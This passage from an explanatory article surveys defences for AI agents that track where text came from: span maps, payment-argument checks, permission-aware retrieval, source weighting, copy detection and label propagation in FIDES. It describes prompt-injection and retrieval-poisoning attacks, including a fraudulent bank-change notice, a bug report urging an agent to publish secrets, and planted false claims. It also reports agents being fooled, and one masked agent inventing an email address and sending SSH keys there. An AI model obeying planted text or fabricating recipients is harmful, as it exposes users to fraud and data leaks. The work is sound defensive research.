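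The theorem leaves room for a separate store. It does not cover systems in which something outside the network decides whether a tool may run, or networks designed to keep the two kinds of text apart. Researchers have begun to build such networks. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for the separation in any of them. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) then proposed one in *ASIDE*, which rotates the vectors of data tokens to distinguish them from those of instruction tokens. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) go further in *Origin Is All You Need*. Their application gives the model a number from 0 to 3 for every token, which marks it as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. The modified network also uses these numbers in every layer to reduce attention from the assistant's own tokens to outside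 text.

Pant and colleagues count *ASIDE* as an exception to their theorem, which seems generous. Distinct vectors make the source visible to the network, but the network still has to learn how to use that information, and Zverev and colleagues claim only greater robustness. Both designs also require changing and retraining the model, which a company that rents a model through an API usually can't do. The application still has to supply the right label for each token, so it needs to keep a record of sources anyway.

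### Building the store and the span map

The harness gives each item an identifier as soon as the item arrives. The identifier must never come from the item's content. *TRACER* (2026), a method for making agents cite their tool results, numbers the results in order, as in "GoogleSearch_3", which is enough within one session. *MemLineage* uses 128-bit identifiers that need no shared counter, so they suit memories that outlast a session.

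When the record is kept outside the prompt, the harness fills it in. In *ROPE*, a defence by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a fixed set of rules called the origin labeler does this outside the agent. It classifies each item by the tool that returned it and by any identity the platform attached, such as the verified sender of an email, but never by the item's wording. It labels each item once, on arrival, and nothing the agent writes later can change the label.

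The record and the original text are stored where the agent's tools can't write. If they were in a file in the project folder, an agent that can run commands there could change them. Fei and colleagues keep their secret keys inside the harness process, outside every file and environment variable that the agent's tools can read. On machines where the agent runs code, they advise isolating the checking software, for example in a sandbox.

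The harness now renders the prompt, which means inserting the items into a template. As *Sightline* (2026) explains in its work on tracing data through model calls, each placeholder in a template occupies a known span of positions in the finished prompt. The harness can therefore write down where each item begins and ends. This list is the span map. Suppose part of Dana's prompt consists of these two lines:

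```
Register: Harbour Lettings, account ending 4417
Notice: From this month, please pay the rent to the account ending 9082.
```

The map for them is short.

| Characters | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | "Register: " | Template |
| 11–47 | The register entry | register-0088 |
| 48–56 | Line break and "Notice: " | Template |
| 57–120 | The notice | notice-0312 |

If the fraudster adds a fake "Register:" line to the notice, the last span gets longer, and the fake line still belongs to notice-0312. For uses that need token positions instead of character positions, the harness has to prevent a token from crossing a boundary, for example by tokenizing each piece separately.

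*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) sketches a related string type that keeps a record of its source when a program joins or cuts text. The design is untested and, like the span map, doesn't cover a model's output, which is new text. When the assistant writes an account number into a payment call, for example, that number has no position in the prompt and no label.

Before the payment runs, the check therefore has to connect the number to a source again. In *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness freezes the call's arguments so that the agent can't swap them after the check. It then looks for each argument in a map of known values. Ma and colleagues require a sensitive value to appear whole in text from a source that the policy accepts, so "notevil.com" in the text doesn't count as a match for "evil.com". If Dana's policy accepts account numbers only from her messages and the register,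 the account ending 4417 passes. The account ending 9082 appears only in the notice and the model-written summary, so the harness refuses the payment or asks Dana.

This kind of matching can accept wrong numbers and reject correct ones. It shows that the number is in the register, but not that the register was the right place to look, so the assistant could still pay the wrong registered landlord. And if the assistant reformats a correct number or calculates a correct total, the check can reject it because no source contains that exact string.

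The timing of the check also matters because, as Li and colleagues note, the final arguments, the items already read and the user's request are first available together just before a tool runs. A check made when the notice arrived couldn't have determined whether the assistant would summarise it or take an account number from it.

### What a hidden record costs

A model that never sees where its text came from can't take the source into account. If Dana asks whether her landlord has changed banks, the assistant can answer without calling the payment tool, so no payment check runs. A good answer depends on the model noticing that an unverified email contradicts the company's register. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading replies from the scope of their defence. Visible labels can help here. Han (2026) reports in *The Envelope Layer* that genuine warnings cut the share of attacks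 that models went along with by 56 to 61 percentage points, although a forged line about the sender reduced the benefit.

Hiding the content as well as its source causes worse problems. Ma and colleagues compare *ROPE* with PFI, a defence that replaces untrusted content with placeholders before the model plans its actions. In one test, the user asked the agent to send SSH keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. Because PFI had masked the addresses, the agent invented one and sent the keys there. With *ROPE*, which left the inbox readable and checked the address afterwards, the agent completed the task.

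The overall results are consistent with this. On AgentDyn without attacks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, completed 36.7% of tasks with *ROPE*, 15.0% with PFI and 46.7% with no defence. *ROPE* and PFI also differ in other ways, so masking may not explain the whole gap between them.

The separate store also takes work to build, though it needn't be slow. Fei and colleagues' checks took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request. Most of the work is in catching every route by which text enters or changes. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, can't track what a command does internally, so it compares the project folder before and after the command runs. It compares at most 20,000 files, doesn't fingerprint files over 512 MB and keeps only a short preview of tool arguments longer than 4 KB. It marks any step where it reaches one of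 these limits, so an investigator can at least see where the record is incomplete.

Keeping the store consistent with the prompt is harder. If the harness builds the span map and then shortens the register entry to save space, every later position shifts, and part of the notice falls in the register's span. To avoid this, the same function should render the prompt and build the map, and the map should include a hash of the finished prompt. *MemLineage* similarly stores, for each memory, a hash of the prompt from which the agent wrote it. The facts behind a decision can also change while the harness is making it. Li and colleagues use one counter for changes to the history and labels and another for changes to the policy, so every decision refers to a definite state. They refuse a call if it depends on a resource that the harness can neither copy nor version.

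An attacker who can write to the store can defeat the check. Fei and colleagues found that a filter relying on metadata worked inside one process but accepted replayed messages once they passed through a file the agent could edit. Records that pass through writable files need authentication codes, but Fei and colleagues say the codes are unnecessary if the agent can't write to the store.

The agent can corrupt a trusted source through a permitted action. If Dana's assistant is allowed to update the payee register, it could copy the number ending 9082 from the notice into it. The next payment check would find the number in the register and approve it. Ma and colleagues prevent this by checking writes too. A value may enter a trusted record only if the platform generated it or it passes a rule at least as strict as every rule under which the agent might later use it.

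### A readable copy and an authoritative store

In the combined design, the harness writes a short version of the record into the prompt but never reads it back. For the notice, the line might be "notice-0312: email, sender unverified, retrieved 5 October". The hashes can stay in the store, since the model can't reliably check them. After a compaction, the harness can write the lines again from the store instead of relying on the summary to preserve them.

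The readable copy can make the assistant more careful, for example by prompting it to ask Dana about the new account, but it can't give the assistant permission to do anything. If the model names a source for a value, the harness treats that as a claim to check. *TRACER* similarly requires each sentence in a written answer to name a tool result and include a quotation that matches the stored result character for character. An invented quotation fails this check, but a genuine one may still not support the sentence.

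Rajagopalan and Rao describe the underlying principle as separating the unpredictable process of generating instructions from the process of verifying them, which can be predictable. They borrow it from fault-tolerant computing, where a reliable check surrounds hardware that may fail. The systems of Ma and colleagues and Fei and colleagues already work this way. In *ROPE*, the agent reads everything while the check uses the labeler's records. In the other system, the agent reads the compaction summary while the policy comes only from the user's authenticated messages. Neither system adds source lines to the prompt, so their results support the separate store but don't test the readable copy.

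If a fake source line in the notice fools the assistant, the payment check still refuses the account ending 9082, because the check reads the source from the store. The email to Dana's manager has less protection. A faithful summary of the notice should mention the new account, so the payment rule doesn't apply, and the manager could assume the account number is verified. The harness can reduce that risk by adding the source line to the outgoing email.

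## How can provenance guide what enters the context?

The payment check runs after the assistant has read everything, and it doesn't run at all if Dana only wants an answer. The harness can also use the provenance records earlier, to choose what the assistant reads.

Suppose Dana asks whether the city's new rent cap covers her flat, and the assistant searches the company's files and the web. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search finds. An ordinary RAG system picks documents by relevance alone. A harness with provenance records can pick them in six steps.

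| Step | Record field it reads | Effect on Dana's question |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Confidentiality level in the label, compared with Dana's access rights | Removes a legal memo about a colleague's lease |
| Relevance ranking | None, since it compares the text with the question | Puts pages about the cap ahead of other housing news |
| Freshness | Times | Drops an old council page that has expired |
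| Source reliability | Producer | Gives each source a weight |
| Independence | Producer, and the parent items in the retrieval path | Counts three reprints of one press release once |
| Decision | Trust class for this purpose | Admits, quarantines or excludes each remaining item |

Before any of these steps, the harness should recompute each item's hash, since a record is no use if it describes a different text. It should check permissions next, so that no later step processes text that Dana isn't allowed to see.

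### Permissions at retrieval time

The search should run with Dana's permissions. If it used the assistant's own account, which may cover every department, Dana could get files through the assistant that she can't open herself. It would be simpler to put every result in the context and instruct the model to tell Dana only what she may know, but this fails as soon as someone gets the model to ignore the instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". They recommend limiting the query itself to the user's permissions through the company's existing access system.

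Some systems search everything and remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this as insufficient on its own, because the store has already released the passage and one faulty filter can let it through. Filtering this late also means that if the ten best matches are all forbidden, Dana gets no results, even though the eleventh might have answered her question.

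*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) surveys 118 papers on RAG defences. In one study it cites, late filtering exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of basic queries. In another, rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The starting rates differ so much that the two studies probably measured different things. Both results support checking early, but they don't show how much it helps.

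An early check usually filters passages by metadata. The store keeps access attributes with each passage, and the search skips passages whose attributes don't match the user. A policy change may then require updating every passage, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends a separate store for the most sensitive documents. Asking a model to judge permissions seems to work less well. *ARBITER* (2025) tests a language-model role filter and reports 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines wrong refusals and wrong approvals into one number. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same task.

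Even a clarifying question can leak information. If Dana asks about "the Harbour dispute" and the assistant replies by listing two confidential cases with that name, she learns that both exist. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking permissions before the system shows the user any possible matches. Document permissions also can't stop a model from combining several harmless passages into a sensitive conclusion, so *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a second check, on individual names and facts, just before the text enters the model.

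### Freshness

The harness can drop an item whose expiry date has passed and fetch a new copy of one it retrieved too long ago. Choosing between two versions is harder, since the newer one may be fraudulent. It is safer to let a newer item replace an older one only if both come from the same verified producer. The council's new page would replace its old one, but a blog post from yesterday would not replace either.

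The dates have to come from the record because attackers can lie about dates in the documents they plant. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CorruptRAG, that plants a single document saying the correct answer is outdated and the attacker's answer is current. *ToxicRAG* adds an invented account of how the fact changed and cites several supposedly independent authorities. These authorities all appear in one document by one producer, so a harness that counts producers would count them once.

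Showing the model correct dates doesn't reliably make it choose the newer option. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a test in which an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to choose the software package with the more recent date in a named field. When the older package's description contained a false sentence, such as a claim that it was the maintained successor, the agent chose that package in 45 of 72 cases, sometimes after quoting both dates correctly. Without the false sentence, it made no errors. A freshness rule should therefore run in the harness's own code.

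### Weighting sources

When the remaining documents disagree, the harness can let them vote and give reliable sources more weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a source is right with probability p. If the source answers "yes", that report is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". For independent sources these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each source's vote therefore gets

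weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that is right half the time has a weight of zero. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the formula to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it gives the best possible decision if the sources are independent and each one's probability of being right, p, is known.

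Sources are independent here if, once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Copies aren't independent. Suppose the assistant finds five passages about the rent cap, each from a source that is right 80% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.39. The council and a tenants' charity each studied the rules and say the cap covers Dana's flat. Three news sites say it doesn't, but all three reprinted one press release from a landlords' association.

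| Counting method | Cap covers the flat | Cap doesn't cover the flat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passage votes | 2 × 1.39 = 2.77 | 3 × 1.39 = 4.16 | Not covered, with odds of 4 to 1 |
| One vote per original producer | 2 × 1.39 = 2.77 | 1 × 1.39 = 1.39 | Covered, with odds of 4 to 1 |

More accurate sources would hardly have helped, because the council and the charity would each have had to be right more than 89% of the time to outweigh the three copies.

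The harness has to merge copies by their original producer. The three news sites are different publishers, so counting websites would still give three votes. The harness can merge the copies only if their records name the association as the author or the press release as the parent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model that grades citations to apply a similar test, based on where each source's support ultimately comes from. Two sources count as independent if they rest on separate interviews, measurements or datasets.

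### Finding copies without a record

Most web pages don't list a parent source, so the harness often has to detect copies from the text. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They also gave four language models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive; its share rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

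Warning a model in the prompt that reports are copied can do too little or too much, depending on the model. When a note explained that all three reports were reprints of one story, phi4 still accepted 82% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none, but it also rejected every true claim that came with the note.

Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for exact copies and 14% for copies reworded by a model. It was 34% when the reworded copies also contained invented details. Removing copies also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for one of the two models tested and 10 points for the other.

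These results depend on the detector. A comparison of shared phrases found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the reworded ones. A second test, which looks for names and numbers missing from the earlier article, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites. But it recognised only 17% of the articles that a journalist had written from the same source as someone else, since journalists usually add details. Recording each article's parent would settle such cases without guesswork. Neither method helps against outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

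### Estimating reliability

The voting formula needs a value of p for each source, and checking facts by hand is slow. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, a method that estimates p by comparing sources with one another. A model answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents. In the first round, every source has the same weight, and the most common answer to each question counts as correct. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the answers counted as correct. Its weight in the next round is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and the process repeats until the weights settle.

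This weight is zero for a source that is right one time in N, which suits questions with many possible answers. It separates good sources from mediocre ones less sharply than the logarithmic formula does. With nine sources, two that are right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 8.8, so they outvote one that is right 90% of the time, which has a weight of 7.1. On a yes/no question, the logarithmic formula would give the better source more weight than the other two combined.

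Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with simulated sources on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, three standard sets of factual questions. They used 200 questions from each to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. In one setting, reliability varied smoothly around an average of 60%, and in the other, each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. RA-RAG consistently gave more accurate answers than ordinary RAG and unweighted voting.

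However, the estimate measures agreement. Sites that copy each other would agree on most test questions and get high scores, so the harness should merge copies before estimating.

Critics can also object that reliability scores entrench established sources. A new source starts at p = 0.5, which gives it no weight in the logarithmic vote. RA-RAG compounds this when it answers users, because it consults sources in order of reliability and stops once it has enough relevant ones. A new source that correctly contradicts the established view also loses reliability for doing so. But ignoring the source can make answers worse. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), filtering documents by the apparent authority of their source improved answers more than filtering by relevance or usefulness. Scoring sources against independently checked answers would reduce the unfairness, because a new source could then gain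 weight by being right when the others were wrong.

### Using contradictions between documents

A harness can also check whether documents contradict each other, without scoring their sources. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer the question once from each document alone. A second model tests every pair of answers for contradiction. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and breaks ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher.

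They tested this by planting a prompt injection in one of ten retrieved documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that takes a majority vote on keywords.

| Method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
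| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

Shen and colleagues also prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction test rarely errs, the chance that a planted document survives shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect contradiction test, the method works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents.

That guarantee depends on the number of documents, so it can fail when some are copies. On Dana's question, the three reprints agree with each other and contradict the other two passages, so ReliabilityRAG would keep the reprints as the largest consistent group and discard the council and charity passages. Merging the reprints first would leave three documents, and the council and charity passages would then form the largest consistent group.

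### Standing by subject

A single reliability score also doesn't show which subjects a source is reliable on. *A Logic of Expertise* (2021) gives the example of an economist who correctly says that vaccination will help the economy but wrongly says that the vaccine causes health problems. The report becomes true if the reader ignores the part about health, which is outside the economist's expertise.

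Louck and colleagues propose a related check on what agents read, based on standing, which means that a speaker is entitled to make a claim about a given subject. In their main example, an agent must choose between two software packages, connreef and poolwarden. Poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in the package's description that connreef "was frozen upstream". The text contains no instruction, and the publisher did write it, so a check on instructions or on origin would not flag it.

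The check reduces each claim to its speaker, subject, kind and value. It admits the claim if the speaker is talking about itself, or if the platform has designated the speaker for that kind of claim. For example, poolwarden's publisher may describe poolwarden but may not announce that connreef is frozen. The check doesn't need to establish whether connreef is frozen, which no package registry records. It takes the speaker from the registry's publisher field, and a language model extracts the rest from the text.

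Louck and colleagues built 72 attack cases from four package registries and tested them on two models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 131 of 144 decisions. The check flagged all 72 cases, and removing the flagged sentence stopped 130 of the 131 attacks. None of 348 choices between honest packages changed. In a larger set of 645 honest pairs, the check flagged six.

Labelling the sentences was far less effective. When the harness rewrote every description as a statement by its publisher, the attack on one model still succeeded in all 72 cases. The model repeated who had made the claim but still relied on it. Adding a warning that nobody had checked such statements reduced the number of successes to 51.

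These results call for some caution because all the attack sentences were constructed and the check depends on the model that reads the claims. Two such models flagged eight honest pairs between them but agreed on only two. Removing the sentence didn't always work as well on 13 other models, where the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions and 44 of those 426 attacks still succeeded after the removal. A genuine security warning about somebody else's package also looks like an attack, so Louck and colleagues say that platforms must designate recognised security teams or the check will suppress their warnings.

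The check also lets through false claims that publishers make about their own products. Similarly, if the landlord's email about Dana's rent were verified, a claim in it about the landlord's own bank account would pass, even if a fraudster had broken into the mailbox. In the actual record, the author is unknown, so the check has no speaker to compare with the subject.

### Admission, quarantine or exclusion

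An admitted item enters the context, ideally with a line about its source. The model that writes the answer receives only facts extracted from a quarantined item, not the item itself. An excluded item is not used at all. The decision, like the trust class, depends on the purpose. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the query, the user's identity, the sources and their versions, and the reason for each permission decision. This record later helps to explain an incident.

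The main threat at this stage is poisoned retrieval, in which an attacker plants documents for the search to find. The 2024 attack PoisonedRAG started much of this research by showing that a handful of crafted passages could dominate the results. Newer defences stop most such attacks in tests. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) groups similar passages, looks for the typical structure of planted text and has a model check the evidence for consistency. When the attacker couldn't see inside the search model, TRIS cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Accuracy, which had fallen to 13–33% under attack, recovered to 58–76%.

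*TRIS* judges documents by their text, which an attacker can rewrite. *RAGSentinel* (2026) raises this objection to every defence that relies only on surface features of the text. Quarantining untrusted text relies less on spotting the planted document. In Yu, Xing and colleagues' *Cordon-MAS* (2026), one agent extracts evidence, another compares it across sources, and a third writes the answer without reading untrusted text. Across five datasets, attack success fell by 92.4% relative to a system with no defence.

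Strict filters can remove the only relevant document. Metales and colleagues simulated a rule that accepts a claim only after two apparently independent reports. When 80% of the true claims had a single source, the rule accepted 22% of all true claims. It also accepted more than 40% of the copied lies, because the detector missed some copies. A true report often has only one source at first, so the harness could admit a single-source document and mark it as unconfirmed, or at least notify the assistant that it excluded something relevant. It shouldn't do either for documents that failed the permission check, because their existence may be confidential.

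A reliable source can contain a planted passage. Anyone can post on a respected forum, so the harness should score the post's author separately from the site. If an attacker plants text in a highly scored source, the high score increases the harm. For searches that return 50 documents, Shen and colleagues use a version of their method that draws 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents. The top document appears in about four of the samples, while the last has about a 2% chance of appearing in any. With Mistral-7B, a small model, accuracy on questions about recent news was 72% both without an attack and with the planted document ranked last, but 54% with it ranked first.

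## How do labels carry over when text is combined?

After the harness chooses what to admit, the assistant uses it to write new text, such as a summary, a memory note or a request to pay. That text needs a label too, and the rule that determines it is called propagation. The usual rule is about fifty years old and comes from research on computers that had to stop a program from copying a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

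### The lattice and the merge rule

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns files, variables and users to security classes and defines which classes information may flow between. The simplest version has two classes, unconfidential and confidential. Its only requirement is that confidential information can't flow into an unconfidential place.

A result computed from two inputs needs its own class. Suppose a program may write a + b to a public file but may not write a there. It could set b to zero and write the sum, which is a. So the result's class must be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. It shouldn't be more restrictive than necessary, because a place that may receive each input separately should be able to receive both together. The class that meets both conditions is the least upper bound, or join. A lattice is an ordered set in which every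 pair of classes has a join and a greatest lower bound, though agent systems need only the join.

Denning dealt with confidentiality, but the same mathematics works for integrity, which concerns whether an attacker could have influenced the data. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but not the other way round. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels each item as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Because each kind of label has only two levels, the join of two labels is the more restrictive one.

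A harness with provenance records also has to merge the origins. For a text z made from items x and y, the cautious rule is

origins(z) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y)

trust(z) = the lower of trust(x) and trust(y)

confidentiality(z) = the higher of confidentiality(x) and confidentiality(y)

Suppose Dana's company treats its payee register as confidential and outside mail as public. If the assistant summarizes her request, the register entry and the notice, their labels combine as follows.

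| Text | Origins | Trust | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | request-0001 | Trusted | Public |
| Register entry | register-0088 | Trusted | Confidential |
| Notice | notice-0312 | Untrusted | Public |
| Summary | All three | Untrusted | Confidential |

The summary is labeled untrusted because of the notice and confidential because of the register, so its label is more restrictive than that of any single input.

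Costa and colleagues also describe a richer version in which labels are sets of people. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read an item, and combined text gets the intersection of the sets. An integrity label is the set of people who could have written the item, and combined text gets the union. If only Dana and finance may read the register entry, and only Dana and her landlord may read the notice, then only Dana may read a text based on both. Her manager therefore couldn't receive the summary, even if it contained nothing from the register.

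### How everything becomes untrusted

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value. If one line adds the rent to a late fee and another copies a name, the tracker can show that the fee didn't affect the name. A language model computes its output from the whole context, and no method reliably shows which inputs affected which words. Costa and colleagues' basic rule therefore gives every output the joined label of everything in the context.

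In Dana's session, the context is trusted after her request and stays trusted when the assistant looks up the register. When the notice arrives, the context becomes untrusted, and so does everything the assistant writes from then on, including a request to pay the correct account ending 4417. If the assistant then saves a memory note, it is untrusted too, and next month's session becomes untrusted as soon as the assistant reads the note.

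Early secure computers had the same problem. Denning describes ADEPT, a time-sharing system in which a program's security class rose with the files it opened and never fell. Researchers now call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, when every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

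Enforcing a policy on labels for the whole context can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo without any attacks. It completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. When the harness tracked labels for the whole context and refused calls that broke the policy, those figures fell to 37.5% and 20.0%.

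Splitting the work among several agents helps somewhat, because one agent's context can stay free of a label that another's has picked up. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with abstract tasks of up to 20 tool calls and no language model. They measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. This share was lower when agents could pass results directly to each other, because an intermediary picks up the label of whatever it forwards. Across nine layouts, the share fell as the density of connections rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced it.

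However, even the ideal layout for each task left some calls under the stricter label. Adding agents also adds connections to monitor, and in the densest layouts the number of connections grows with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss and systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

Better tracking is another option. Costa and colleagues describe a method from earlier research that looks for a small set of messages sufficient to produce a similar answer. It then regenerates the answer from only those messages, so the answer inherits only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. A graded label would be a poor guide for Dana's payment, though, because a fraudulent account number contains little information but is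 enough to send the money to the wrong account.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, keeps most untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It still uses the whole-context rule, but the planning model's context stays trusted for longer.

FIDES starts by labelling messages. The system prompt and the user's request are normally trusted and public. Tools label their results, either as a whole or field by field. An email could therefore have a trusted arrival time, recorded by the company's server, and an untrusted body.

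The planning loop, which is ordinary code, keeps a running label for the conversation. It sends the conversation to the planning model and gives the reply the conversation's label. If the reply is a tool call, the call gets the same label.

When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The conversation's label doesn't change, because the model hasn't read the text. Fields that wouldn't raise the label stay visible. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid fields only when they were untrusted, so Dana's assistant could still read the confidential register entry.

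When the planning model needs a summary of a notice it can't read, it can send a question and the variable's name to a separate model that has no tools. The harness gives that model the hidden text and stores the answer in a new variable, which carries the joined label of the question and the text. An instruction planted in the notice could spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't make the separate model call a tool.

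Before each tool call, the harness replaces variable names with their contents and checks the labels against a policy. One of Costa and colleagues' policies allows a consequential action only if the call is trusted. Another allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

```
1. read_emails(...)                       -> #read_emails_0 (untrusted, hidden)
2. query_llm("Summarise", #read_emails_0) -> #query_llm_0 (untrusted, hidden)
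3. send_message(manager, #query_llm_0)
4. lookup_payee("Harbour Lettings")       -> account ending 4417 (trusted)
5. pay(account ending 4417)
```

The planning model chose both the recipient and the account without reading the notice. A policy can set a separate rule for each argument, so it can allow an untrusted message body and still require a trusted recipient. A similar rule would refuse an account number taken from the notice.

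This works because the notice doesn't affect which tools the assistant should call. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. If Dana asked the assistant to do whatever the notice required, the planning model would have to read it. FIDES lets the model inspect a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later tool calls.

### What the tests found

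The table shows Costa and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
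| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, averaged over the four settings. The exception was travel, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context. The checks therefore did not lower the basic agent's score there, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

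Some of the remaining failures are intentional. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy is meant to prevent that when the file is untrusted.

The zeros in the table leave out three attacks that AgentDojo's own code counted as successful against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, under criteria such as the policy having blocked the call or the attack having changed some text without changing the agent's actions. They also chose the labels with knowledge of the attacks, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no such list of attacks to work from, so the tests show that enforcement works when the labels are right but give little evidence of how often they would be right.

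FIDES also tracks only explicit flows, in which data moves from one place to another. Denning contrasts these with implicit flows, in which a choice reveals something about the data it depends on. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, anyone who sees b learns something about a, even though the program never copied a. An agent that posts a public message only when a confidential figure is high leaks information in the same way. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every public action once the agent has read something confidential.

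*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 scenarios with implicit control flow and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which nothing had carried over from the source. The paper also introduces a rival tracker, NeuroTaint, which missed three and wrongly flagged one, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, both kinds of error are to be expected from FIDES's design.

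### Microsoft's release and the bug report

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The release adds a third level of confidentiality, above private, for credentials and personal data. Developers label their data sources and specify what each tool accepts, and the framework merges the labels.

Microsoft demonstrates it with the malicious bug report, which tells the agent to read a file of secrets and publish the contents. The developer has switched off hiding for the demonstration, so the planning model reads the planted paragraph and might obey it.

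| Requested call | Label of the result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | The context becomes untrusted |
| Read the secrets file | Trusted, private | The context also becomes private |
| Post a comment | None | The framework refuses, because this tool accepts only public context |
| Write to a file | None | The framework refuses, because this tool doesn't accept untrusted context |

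The framework lets the agent read the secrets because reading them doesn't publish them. In this example, only the private label blocks the comment. A confidentiality limit wouldn't stop the agent from posting harmful content that was already public, such as a link to malware, so a careful developer would also make the comment tool refuse untrusted context.

By default, the framework hides untrusted results as FIDES does. With hiding off, one bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages and labels that weaken after compaction. Weakening labels looks risky because a fraudulent account number can survive compaction, as one did in Dana's case.

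Microsoft's documentation also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can find legitimate calls that the policy would refuse. In another mode, the framework asks a person to approve each refused call, which helps only if the requests are rare enough for people to read.

### Reducing the number of approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests compared label tracking with the wrong baseline, an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking permission. Real agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask before many actions, so a fairer test would count how many approvals each agent needs.

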